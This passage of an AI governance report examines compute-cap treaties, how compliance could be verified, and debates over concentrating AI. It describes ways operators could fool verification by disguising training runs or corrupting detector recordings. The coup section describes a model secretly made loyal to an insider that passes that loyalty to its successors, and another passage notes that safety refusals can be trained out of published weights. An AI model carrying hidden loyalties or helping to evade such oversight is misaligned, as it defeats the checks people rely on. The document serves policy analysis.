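Members can use trade restrictions to encourage other countries to join. Under the MIRI draft, they would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chip-making equipment to non-members, and they could also stop renting them computing power. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention may not trade certain chemicals with non-members, and similar restrictions encouraged countries to join the ozone agreement. While a few companies dominate chip production, most countries would find it hard to build frontier models without the members' help.

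If a non-member trained a prohibited model anyway, the MIRI draft would permit members to attack it. Members would promise not to retaliate against such an attack, but the promise would not bind the non-member. The legal basis is also doubtful, because the UN Charter recognises self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not an armed attack. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to prevent a future threat, the Security Council condemned it unanimously. A strike on a nuclear-armed country such as Russia or India could also start the kind of catastrophe the treaty is supposed to prevent, so members would have to persuade those countries to join before the treaty took effect.

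## How compliance with a treaty could be verified

A government that limits its own AI companies under a treaty will want evidence that the other members are doing the same. Inspectors would have to establish where AI chips are and what they are being used for, and check that no member has a large undeclared site. No international body does this today. Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states cannot yet verify rules on the computations inside data centres, but could after about five years of serious effort (*Verification for International AI Governance*, 2025).

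### Why inspectors would watch chips

Training a frontier model takes chips, data and algorithms. People can copy data and algorithms in seconds, and nobody can count the copies or show that none exist. Chips are easier to track because they are physical objects that cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and a frontier training run needs thousands of them and a lot of electricity. Very few companies make them. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

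Inspectors would have to check how a country uses its AI chips as well as how many it has, because the same chips can train a harmless model or a dangerous one. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) compares the chips to uranium centrifuges, which can make fuel for power stations or, if they run for longer in a different arrangement, material for bombs. Nuclear inspectors therefore check how a country uses its centrifuges.

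### How many chips a forbidden run needs

Suppose a chip can do 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of an Nvidia H100, and a training run achieves 40% of that. In a day, one chip does 10^15 × 0.4 × 86,400, or about 3.5 × 10^19 operations. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 29,000 chip-days, or 1,000 chips running for 29 days, for example. The figures in the table are based on a 100-day run and about a kilowatt of power per chip, including cooling.

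| Size of run | Chip-days | Chips needed to finish in 100 days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 290 | 3 | 3 kW |
| 10^24 FLOP | 29,000 | 290 | 290 kW |
| 10^25 FLOP | 290,000 | 2,900 | 2.9 MW |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2.9 million | 29,000 | 29 MW |

Inspectors enforcing a cap of 10^26 operations per training run would have to find sites that hold tens of thousands of chips and use as much power as a town. Under the ceiling of 10^24 in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, they would need to find sites with a few hundred chips, or fewer if the training run took longer.

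The draft's 16-chip limit on undeclared clusters is meant to address this. At the speed assumed here, 16 chips would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations. The earlier estimate of two years assumes 50% utilization and less precise arithmetic, which is twice as fast. But 16 chips would need only 18 days to reach 10^22 operations, the level at which the draft's monitoring begins. The lower threshold would therefore work at declared sites, but compliance elsewhere would depend mostly on honesty.

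### The layers of verification

No single method is enough to verify compliance, so *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND that had not been peer reviewed, proposes six largely independent layers. A cheat who gets past one layer may still be caught by another. Three layers are technical: security features inside chips, taps on network cables, and sensors that measure things like power use. The others are whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. The table also includes methods for finding and inspecting sites.

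| Layer | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Tracking chips from factory to owner | Companies keep records; an international registry is only proposed |
| Checking a chip's location by signal delay | Prototype |
| Declared sites and inspections | In use for nuclear and chemical treaties; proposed for AI |
| Satellite images and power data | Exist, and work for large sites |
| Security features built into chips | Exist on leading chips; their use for verification needs more research |
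| Network taps | Detailed design |
| Power sensors | Laboratory tests on single chips |
| Re-running samples of declared work | Proposed, with unsolved technical problems |
| Interviews with staff | Used by weapons inspectors; proposed for AI |
| Whistleblower programmes | Exist in some national laws; an international one is proposed |
| National intelligence | Exists |

### Finding the chips

New chips are the easiest to track. Because so few factories make them, a treaty body could register each chip when it is made and follow it to a declared data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody could build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today, and that treaty members could halt production at any factory they could not track.

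A trusted server can also help to verify a chip's location by sending the chip a request and timing the response. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so a 10-millisecond round trip proves that the chip is within 1,500 km of the server. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a rudimentary prototype for H100s and reports that Nvidia is developing its own version. The check fails if a different chip responds. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee, 2026) proposes preventing this by recording, before each chip is sold, the tiny manufacturing differences that identify it.

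These checks need the owner's cooperation. *5G CATS* (2026), which proposes a rival location system, notes that Nvidia's existing monitoring of its customers' chips is opt-in. Scher and colleagues point out that an owner could decline to update a chip's software, and conclude that inspectors must first find the chips by other means.

Chips that companies have already sold are much harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that investigators could trace many of the others too, leaving about a million unaccounted for. A 10^24 run could be completed in 100 days with 290 chips, which is 0.03% of a million. Investigators who know who owns a chip may still not know which building it is in, and Epoch's survey of large data centres located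 only 15% of the chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100s, because their cooling equipment is distinctive. At 1,000 chips the cooling looks like a hospital's or a hotel's, and at 100 it is not distinctive. These limits come from a single open study, so intelligence agencies may do better. In that study, a program recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed every one below.

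A site with 10,000 chips would need 290 days to complete a training run of 10^26 operations, but only three days for one of 10^24. Satellite images are therefore useful for checking compliance with a high compute ceiling, but provide only weak evidence of compliance with the lower one in the MIRI draft. Even large sites are harder to detect reliably this way if someone is trying to hide them, and Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out a concealed site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

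Electricity records have similar limits. A site using 100 kW is hard to pick out among millions of medium-sized commercial customers. A large site stands out more, but a state could power it without using the public grid. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s need about 130 MW and notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers are in that range.

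If tracking worked for all new chips, members would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the treaty began. That first count would be the hardest part, and each government would suspect the others of leaving chips out.

### Checking what the chips do

At a declared site, the simplest check is to switch the chips off and make sure they stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten treat this as the fallback when inspectors cannot tell what the chips are doing. It is reliable but would also stop lawful uses of AI. Scher and colleagues would instead begin with continuous physical access to the chips, to let inspectors tell whether they were training new models or running existing ones.

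Shavit's 2023 design is an early plan for doing more of this work automatically. It has four steps:

1. Software built into each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model weights in its memory.
2. The developer keeps a record of each training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random, match their snapshots to the records, and re-run parts of the training to check that it would have produced those weights.
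4. Countries that make chips track their sales, so that nobody can keep a secret stock out of the inspectors' sample.

Inspectors can receive a hash of the weights instead of the weights themselves. A hash is a short string that a computer calculates from the data. Changing the data changes the hash, and in practice nobody can work backwards from the hash to the data. Shavit presented this approach as an outline whose parts still had to be invented. One of the hardest parts is detecting code and data designed to fool a partial re-run, which Baker and colleagues list as an open problem. Honest re-runs can also give slightly different results, so inspectors need to know how much difference to tolerate.

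Inspectors can use power sensors to tell whether a chip is training a model or running one, because the two draw current in different patterns. This doesn't require trusting the owner's software. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) recorded 930 five-second samples from one Nvidia H200 chip. Their program distinguished training, running a model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on models it had not seen before. They then disguised training in four ways and tested a hardened version of the program on each disguise without having shown it that disguise before. For three of the four, it still detected at least 99% of the training.

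*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) describes a cheaper approach that uses the chip's own readings. Its tests covered 93 training jobs, 59 of them disguised as something else. But an owner might falsify the chip's readings, so Gargiulo and Kulp prefer a sensor outside it.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports the newest test, which dates from 24 November. Kimpson fitted a detector only to recordings of an H200 GPU's supply current during permitted work. The detector flagged anything that looked different, so it needed no examples of cheating. In a day of recordings, it caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

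These results are promising, but they come from one chip running a small model, against an operator who did not adapt to the detector. At the same false-alarm rate, a site with 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would need a way to combine signals from many chips before investigating. More seriously, an operator who corrupts the original recordings can make the detector miss training without raising any alarm. Inspectors would have to control what the chips do during those recordings, and later test the detector with training they run themselves. Kimpson found that such a test exposes only some of these failures.

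**Network taps.** A company gains little from a secret training run if it cannot move the finished model out of the data centre. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) designed a device that sits on every cable between a data centre and the outside world and hashes all the traffic. Inspectors can later pick hashes at random and require the company to produce the matching data for a confidential check. If 0.1% of the records are false, checking 3,200 at random gives a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, regardless of the amount of traffic.

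The device cannot prevent a secret run, and it works only if guards or cameras ensure that nothing leaves by another route. Cankaya and colleagues had not built a demonstration version when they published the design in June, but they expected that a small team could build one in a few months.

Some leading chips already have a feature called confidential computing, which runs a program in a sealed area and can certify which program ran. In principle, inspectors could use it to check what a chip has been doing without seeing the model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that this still needs research before governments could rely on it for AI chips.

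Trust is the larger obstacle. Harack and colleagues note that nobody can examine the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it, so a government cannot be sure what else a rival's chip does. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip, which the company denied. A new chip feature would also take years to reach most of the world's chips. Harack and colleagues think that separate devices, such as taps and sensors, could be ready after perhaps several months of concentrated work. Both sides could inspect these devices or build them together, since making them does not require the most advanced factories.

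### Proving compliance without giving away secrets

A company could prove what it had trained by giving inspectors its code, data and weights, but these are its most valuable property. Governments would worry that inspections might expose military and intelligence work in the same data centres.

Harack and colleagues propose a way to reduce this conflict. While a data centre is working, it produces hashes of its code, data and results, and the inspectors keep them. If the inspectors later want to check a training run, the company sends the real files to a neutral data centre that both countries built and guard together. The computers there recalculate the hashes to check that the files are the originals, then test whether the run obeyed the treaty, and only the result leaves the data centre. The inspectors can keep their tests secret too, so that companies cannot prepare for them.

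Under this approach, countries would have to trust a data centre instead of each other, and it would hold secrets that intelligence agencies want. No such data centre exists, and Harack and colleagues list how to secure one as a subject for further research. Their five-year estimate depends on someone funding this work.

Scher and colleagues, by contrast, believe their MIRI draft treaty would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it now. The two assessments are compatible because Harack and colleagues look for methods that protect even very sensitive information, while Scher and colleagues accept that inspections may leak some. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could make a treaty's rules credible without exposing the secrets of states or companies, which would make agreement easier. But a treaty could start sooner if governments tolerated more intrusion, and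 a government that believed catastrophe was close would have a good reason to do that rather than wait for the new tools.

Baker and colleagues warn that verification can be abused, and that it could leak secrets, slow innovation and concentrate information and power. They suggest monitoring only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, and requiring several parties to approve any action against a violator. The first suggestion would spare universities and small companies, but it would also miss a training run of 10^24 operations, which needs far fewer chips.

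They are similarly cautious about the technical layers. They found plausible solutions to every problem they identified, but expect that cheats could get around the chip features, taps and sensors until much more research has been done.

### Evidence from people

The layers of verification that rely on people are ready sooner. A treaty could require members to protect and reward staff who report violations and to let inspectors interview engineers in private.

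Whistleblowers are more likely to expose a large secret project than a small one. If each person on a project has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others, a project with 200 people has an 87% chance of exposure that year, and one with 20 people has an 18% chance. Real staff would not decide independently, because a government can choose loyal people and threaten their families. The secret Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, and Western governments understood its scale only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of whistleblowers and interviews unclear.

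A country can gather intelligence on a suspected violator without its permission, but that intelligence is hard to use as proof. An agency may expose its source if it shows its evidence, and otherwise other countries have to take its word. The intelligence about Iraqi weapons that the United States presented to the UN Security Council in 2003 turned out to be wrong. Members of an AI treaty would remember this if one of them claimed to have found a secret data centre and wanted to bomb it.

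Weak layers of verification can be useful in combination. If three layers fail independently and each has a 30% chance of exposing a secret project in time, together they have a 66% chance. In the simple race between two states described earlier, a chance of about 21% was enough to make cheating unattractive. But about a third of the projects that went ahead would still escape exposure in time. Such a system might deter governments that weigh the risks and benefits, but it would be inadequate if a single secret superintelligence would be fatal, as Scher and colleagues believe.

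### What the checks would miss

Shavit acknowledged in 2023 that hundreds of thousands of chips already sold lacked the features his design needed, and that governments might never locate some of them. He expected these chips to matter less as newer ones became much faster. Scher and colleagues reply that the danger depends on how many unmonitored chips exist, not on their share of the total. Who is right depends on whether the treaty's limit on training compute rises as frontier models use more compute. If it does, old chips will eventually be too slow to exceed it, but if it stays at 10^24 FLOP, they will remain dangerous for as long as they work.

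Training spread over many sites is another gap. Rahman (2026) concludes in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that it weakens limits based on the size of a site, but that a chip registry combined with whistleblowers, inspections and intelligence could make monitoring workable again. Harack and colleagues take the pessimistic view that such training will become nearly as efficient as training in one place, so their plans would cover small data centres as well as large ones. Including small data centres would make verification more expensive and subject many more organisations to inspection.

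Training is also getting cheaper, so the sites that inspectors have to find are getting smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten compared tracking new chips, monitoring declared ones and finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as training needs smaller clusters, because the other two tasks involve chips that someone already knows about. If the trend went far enough, ordinary consumer computers would become dangerous. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try.

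Inspectors may also discover a violation too late to contain it. Once someone has trained a forbidden model, they can copy the weights without leaving a trace and run the model on far less hardware than it took to train. Shavit's design could show months later that a violation had occurred, but it did not cover finding every copy.

Chip-based checks reveal little about research on better algorithms, which may need few chips or none. Scher and colleagues propose that inspectors question researchers and look for unfamiliar methods in the medium-sized training runs that the treaty allows. Such methods would suggest that someone had done forbidden research. Checking these runs would catch researchers who used a discovery at a declared site, but not those who saved it for a hidden site.

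Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that a single discovery, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, about as much as two years of ordinary progress. A similar advance would reduce the 290 chips in the earlier example to about 40, and the inspectors might not know about it.

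## What centralised and decentralised AI mean

Licences and treaties would leave fewer people in control of AI. Supporters think this would make a catastrophe less likely, while critics fear what those in control would do. The two sides often argue about different things, because "centralised" can describe who trains frontier models, who holds the weights, who may use the models, who owns the chips, or who makes the rules.

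### Five things the words can mean

A single company or government can control AI in one of these respects while millions of people share it in another.

| Case | Who trains | Who holds the weights | Who may use the model | Who owns the chips | Who makes the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | OpenAI | OpenAI and companies that host its models | Hundreds of millions of people | Largely other companies, such as Microsoft | OpenAI, within many countries' laws |
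| Llama 3.1 | Meta | Anyone who downloads them | Almost anyone | Meta for training; anyone for running it | Meta's licence and national laws |
| China's public chatbots | Many companies | The companies, or anyone if the model is open | The public | Developers and cloud companies | The central government |
| GPT-6 Cyber | OpenAI | OpenAI | Vetted customers | Largely other companies | OpenAI, within national laws |

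OpenAI alone develops ChatGPT, which Altman said in October 2025 was used by 800 million people every week. Those users have no say over the model, which OpenAI can change, limit or withdraw overnight. Meta also trained Llama 3.1 by itself, but it gave up most of its control in July 2024 by publishing the weights. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users must ask Meta for a licence, but Meta can't switch off a copy on someone else's computer.

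AI development is centralised only when a single project in a country or bloc trains frontier models. A government that strictly regulates ten laboratories has centralised the rules but not development. China, for example, has one set of rules but many developers. Its internet regulator had registered 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024.

A developer can hold its own model's weights and still depend on chips owned by other companies to train the next model. Anthropic, for example, has trained Claude largely on chips that belong to Amazon and Google.

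More openness in one respect can mean less in another. When a company publishes the weights of a strong model, many people gain access to them, but fewer developers may pay to train their own models because they can adapt the published one instead.

Misuse and seizures of power depend on different people. A criminal only needs to use a model, preferably unmonitored, so misuse depends mostly on who has the weights and whom the developer agrees to serve. Someone who wants to seize power needs to control the strongest models and many chips, and needs potential opponents to have neither.

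### The argument for concentration

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) makes the best-known general argument for denying most people access to a dangerous technology. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (harmful or mixed), and nobody can put one back. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

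Nuclear weapons turned out to be "grey", meaning harmful but not bound to destroy civilisation, because a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a bomb had needed only a battery, a metal object and some glass. Governments could not have kept the method secret for long or rid the world of glass and batteries, and many cities would have been destroyed.

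Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, police can't reliably stop every individual, states can't reliably solve global problems together, and people have a wide range of motives. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

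This applies to AI only if a model could put mass destruction within reach of a small group. How easy an attack would have to be to threaten civilisation depends on how much damage it would do. Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb. But if the same five people could make a germ that killed billions after a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years.

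The argument also assumes that somebody would choose to destroy civilisation. Bostrom calls the people who would do so even if they suffered greatly themselves the "apocalyptic residual", and finds it plausible that they number more than one in a million. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of such people, for example by persuading some to change their minds, might cut the risk by only 5% or 10%, because with many possible weapons the remaining half would still be more than enough.

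The final condition is that nothing else stops them in time. Threats of punishment don't deter people who are willing to die, and secrecy fails once someone else makes the same discovery. A defence might also come too late or not at all.

If all of this holds, fewer people should be able to use the technology unsupervised. Bostrom's most general remedy is to supervise everyone. He imagines a world in which each person wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, and officers respond when software detects something suspicious. In the same paper he suggests a milder remedy that is closer to the debate about AI. Instead of letting anybody buy a DNA synthesis machine, governments could leave synthesis to a few closely monitored companies that sell it as a service. A closed AI model is similar, because customers get the results without getting the model itself.

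Bostrom points out in a footnote that when people can each take an action independently, the chance that someone takes it approaches certainty as their number grows. If each of N holders has a chance e of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − e)^N. With a one-in-a-million chance per holder, that is about 0.1% for a thousand holders and about 63% for a million.

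This calculation assumes that the holders act independently and that there is no defence. If defences stopped 99% of attempts, the 63% would fall to about 1%. The total is also lower if the holders' risks are linked. Suppose there is only a 10% chance that the model can help with such an attack at all, but if it can, each holder's risk is one in 100,000. The average risk per holder is still one in a million, but the total is about 10%, because there is a 90% chance that the model can't help any of them. The formula shows how quickly small risks can add up, but the values of e and N for a real model have to be estimated separately.

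Concentration would also not solve a second kind of vulnerability that Bostrom describes, in which a few powerful actors have strong incentives to do something disastrous, as two nuclear states would if either could win safely by striking first. He suggests that a race to build superintelligence could create similar incentives. Reducing the number of holders from a million to three would remove most of the apocalyptic residual but leave the race in place. Bostrom proposes effective global governance to address that problem, though he admits it could become a single point of failure.

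### The argument for distribution

People who want to distribute AI widely point out that dictators with unchecked power have killed millions of their own citizens, and that nobody has a reliable way to pick rulers who will stay decent once no one can remove them.

But rulers have always needed other people's cooperation. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to overthrow President Mikhail Gorbachev. According to Bostrom, they had all three of the country's nuclear briefcases. The coup still collapsed within days, partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament.

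Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this check by replacing the soldiers and officials who might refuse. A head of state could insist that military AI obey him personally. An insider at an AI developer could train a model that seems neutral but secretly serves him, and if that model helped to build its successors, it could pass this loyalty on to them. Or the leaders of a company or government could keep for themselves a model far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking and designing weapons.

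There is good evidence that reluctant soldiers have stopped coups, but the argument that AI could replace those soldiers is a forecast. Nobody has yet carried out a coup using AI in place of soldiers, and today's models can't replace an army. Davidson and his co-authors want developers and governments to build AI that refuses to help with coups, let outsiders check models for secret loyalties, and share the strongest capabilities among several parties that can watch each other. They don't conclude that everyone should have every capability.

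Having several holders of very powerful AI reduces the risk that one seizes power only if the others are strong enough to stop it. Suppose each holder has a 10% chance of trying, and a single holder would always succeed. With four holders, if each of an offender's three rivals has an independent 50% chance of stopping it, an attempt succeeds one time in eight, and the chance that someone seizes power is about 5%. If each rival's chance of stopping it is only 30%, the risk rises to about 13%. That is worse than the 10% risk with a single holder, because the extra holders add more possible attempts without adding much protection.

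**Defensive acceleration.** The last part of the argument is that defence improves when many people can work on it. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, builds a programme on this idea in *d/acc* (2025). He wants people to speed up technologies that protect more than they destroy, without giving more power to a central authority. He introduced the idea in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, which Fortune (2023) describes as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen.

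Buterin argues that free societies do best where defence is easy, as in mountainous Switzerland. Where attack is easy, he expects people to fight until the strongest rules, or to accept a protector who never gives up power. His examples of defence include better computer security, tools for spotting false information, and protection against disease. In one scenario, set in 2042, a dangerous virus appears in a city where air filters are common and pocket testers can detect it within days. The outbreak dies away without a lockdown because 60% of people following a simple protocol is enough to stop it.

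Buterin also argues that central authorities are often the source of the danger. His main example is Covid-19. He writes that government-funded research may have started the pandemic, and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne. The WHO's delay is better evidence, because the origin of the virus is still disputed. Buterin adds that governments usually exempt their own armed forces from safety rules, although he considers militaries the most likely creators of a disastrous superintelligence.

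Openness lets many people look for weaknesses but doesn't guarantee that anyone will. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the open-source encryption software OpenSSL, went unnoticed for about two years before researchers found it in 2014. Buterin recognises part of this problem. Defences that everyone may copy are hard to sell, so he wants new ways to pay for them. He also concedes that most of the leading projects in his own fields are proprietary.

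He also makes a larger concession to critics who told him that if superintelligence is only a few years away, there won't be time to build all these defences. He replied that he would first make people liable for the harm their AI does. He would even consider holding people liable if an AI hijacks their equipment on the way to a catastrophe, since this would encourage everyone to secure their computers. Under such a rule, Hugging Face could have been sued if the July attack had been catastrophic.

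If liability weren't enough, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Large AI chips would need weekly signatures from all three of a set of international bodies to keep working. The signatures would apply to every chip or none, so no government could exempt its army. This would centralise control over chips, but not over development, weights or use. Buterin calls it a stopgap because he thinks whatever needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop five years later.

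### What decides between them

Bostrom and Buterin agree on more than their reputations suggest. Both want to speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones, which Bostrom calls differential technological development. But Bostrom doubts that this is enough where attackers would keep the advantage even if both sides had the best possible technology. Buterin assumes that attackers won't keep that advantage in most fields.

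**Attack and defence.** Wider access gives attackers and defenders the same tool, so its effect on safety depends on which side gains more. Going from a thousand holders to a million multiplies the potential attackers by a thousand. To keep the chance of catastrophe the same, defenders would have to cut the share of attacks that succeed by a factor of a thousand, say from one in ten to one in 10,000, which would be hard for any defence. The required cut is smaller if determined attackers could get the capability anyway, by stealing it or using a rival's model, because then wider access adds few attackers and many defenders.

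Irreversible failures deserve more weight than their probability alone suggests, because a society can recover from many other kinds of damage. They include the death of billions and a dictatorship that AI makes permanent. Such a dictatorship would have no human soldiers who could change sides, and it wouldn't need a popular successor. Bostrom writes that if a world government fell to a sufficiently harmful ideology, "it could be game over for political progress".

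A developer can widen access to a model later but can't recall published weights, which is a reason to begin with restrictions. However, if whoever controls the model uses the restricted period to entrench their power, they may never lift the restrictions. Starting with restricted access is reversible only if someone else can force them to widen it.

If rules reliably restrain whoever holds powerful AI, concentrating it in a few hands becomes much less frightening. Rules currently restrain companies to some extent, as the US government's restrictions on Anthropic's models showed, but it is less clear who would restrain a government.

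Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a tentative note from a research organisation, considers a scenario in which one project builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), which quickly leads to superintelligence. AGI is roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. In this scenario, the project's board decides whom the AI obeys. The board could use the AI to automate an economy, build an army and disarm its opponents, and would then be able to choose whether to share power.

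Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely to get that far, because its own government is much stronger at the start and can watch it or take it over. A government's project faces no stronger power at home, though other countries could threaten war or withhold parts needed to make chips. Outsiders would find a coalition of governments even harder to resist, since it could include the whole chip supply chain, but its members could restrain each other.

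For that reason, if such a project might end up governing the world, Forethought tentatively prefers a coalition of democracies with fixed voting shares and an agreement that expires after some years. The satellite consortium Intelsat began with a temporary agreement of this kind in 1964. However, an expiry date is a modest protection, because it works only if the members can still hold each other to it when the date arrives. Advanced AI might let one member ignore the rest, which Intelsat's members never had to worry about with satellites.

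Technical locks could help for longer than promises. Buterin's three signatures are one example. Bostrom similarly suggests designing surveillance systems to work only when several independent parties agree. Such locks have to be in place before one party becomes strong enough to remove them.

### Biology and software security

These considerations lead to different conclusions for different abilities. In software, the defender has several advantages. A company can run a hacking model on its own code before anyone else sees it, and can send a fix to millions of computers within hours. Mozilla, for example, has begun to fix the Firefox flaws that OpenAI found with GPT-6 Cyber. Once a flaw is fixed, attackers cannot use it against an updated browser, however many people have the model.

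The weak point is the delay between releasing a fix for a flaw and installing it. In March 2017 Microsoft released an update for a flaw in Windows. Two months later a malicious program called WannaCry used the same flaw to infect more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, including many in British hospitals that had not installed the update. Hospitals and factories often run old machines that are hard to update, so suddenly discovering many flaws could help attackers at first, even if it helps defenders in the end. But most victims of a cyberattack can restore their systems from backups, which makes mistakes easier to recover from.

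The human body can't be updated remotely the way software can. Researchers published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine in December. That was very fast by historical standards, but about 1.5 million people had already died, according to official counts. A virus also keeps copying itself after its maker has lost control of it, so one successful attack can be enough to cause widespread harm. A single bad actor therefore matters far more in biology than in hacking. Giving a million more scientists the same AI model doesn't shorten clinical trials or factory construction by much.

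There are ways to defend against biological attacks. Filters and ventilation work against airborne germs that nobody has identified yet, which is why Buterin puts so much hope in them. An attacker needs materials and laboratory skill as well as advice, and companies that make DNA can refuse suspicious orders. If buildings had good filters and every DNA company screened its customers, wide access to biological knowledge would be much safer. These defences would take years to put in place, but a developer can release a model in a day.

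For now, this supports giving very few people unsupervised access to AI help with dangerous biology, and giving software defenders broad access to models that can hack, perhaps before others get it. That could change as defences change. The two fields also differ less sharply than this comparison suggests, because a cyberattack on power grids or weapons could do damage that no backup would repair.

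A general-purpose model may be good at both biology and finding software flaws. A developer that keeps the weights can answer a programmer's question about a flaw and refuse a stranger's question about a pathogen. Someone who has downloaded the weights can train the refusals away and use both abilities. So a society that wants different rules for biology and software needs someone to keep control of the weights, unless the developer can leave the dangerous biology out of the model.

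## One developer or several

A society can keep control of model weights without having one developer hold them all. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each train frontier models and keep the weights private. Some people want to merge such companies into a single project, usually because they fear spies, a reckless race between developers, or both.

### What people propose to merge

Most American proposals draw on the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, that the US government would end up in charge. He expected the leading laboratories to "voluntarily" merge (his quotation marks) and Congress to spend trillions on chips and power. He argued that a start-up cannot defend itself against all-out espionage by a state.

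In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI its top recommendation, according to MeriTalk. The plan was milder than its name suggests, because it would leave the leading AI companies separate. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* reports that the commission wanted to give these companies long-term contracts and funding.

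Others prefer the model of CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that 12 European states founded in 1954 to build machines few of them could afford alone. The psychologist Gary Marcus suggested an AI laboratory of this kind in 2017. In 2023 Andrea Miotti, who also drafted the compute-cap treaty, and two colleagues proposed a stricter version that would ban anyone except a single multinational laboratory from developing advanced AI. Other plans that have been compared to CERN are much weaker. In 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, made the comparison for the EU's planned shared computing centres, which were meant to help many companies train their own models.

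Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* instead takes the satellite consortium Intelsat as its model. The United States and eight allies would found a project, hire one or more companies to do the work, and forbid anyone in a member country to train a model above 10^27 FLOP without the project's permission. Its author has since become more hesitant about the idea, partly because ordinary commercial incentives might be enough to make AI safe.

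Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, describes a smaller merger. A single project would do only pre-training and safety testing. It would have to share its models with private companies, which would adapt and sell them. Those companies could compete on price and quality, but nobody would race to do the largest pre-training run.

### Hadshar and Davidson's analysis

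Hadshar and Davidson ask what would change if the West had one AGI project instead of several. They mostly mean American projects, because they assume that nobody outside the United States and China could build AGI soon. A government could create a single project by merging the companies or shutting down all but the leader.

A company with rivals has a reason to skimp on safety to launch first, and a merger would remove the rivals. Hadshar and Davidson therefore expect a merger to reduce racing between Western developers, though perhaps not by much, because teams inside one project can compete with each other and regulation can restrain separate companies. Competition can also improve safety, because rivals scrutinise each other's systems and publish safety research to look responsible.

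It is unclear whether merging the American developers would help or hurt in the race with China. A merged project could pool its chips and get further ahead, which would give it more time to pause when the dangerous stage arrived. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* estimates that pooling computing power would by itself bring the growth of training runs forward by about a year. But China might merge its own developers in response, or try to slow the Americans down, for example by blockading Taiwan. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who expect states to sabotage each other's AI projects, similarly write that a Manhattan Project for AGI "risks prompting hostile countermeasures and escalating tensions" (quoted in Slashdot's *Eric Schmidt Argues Against a 'Manhattan Project for AGI'*, 2025). It would also be hard to justify pausing a project that politicians had created to beat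 China.

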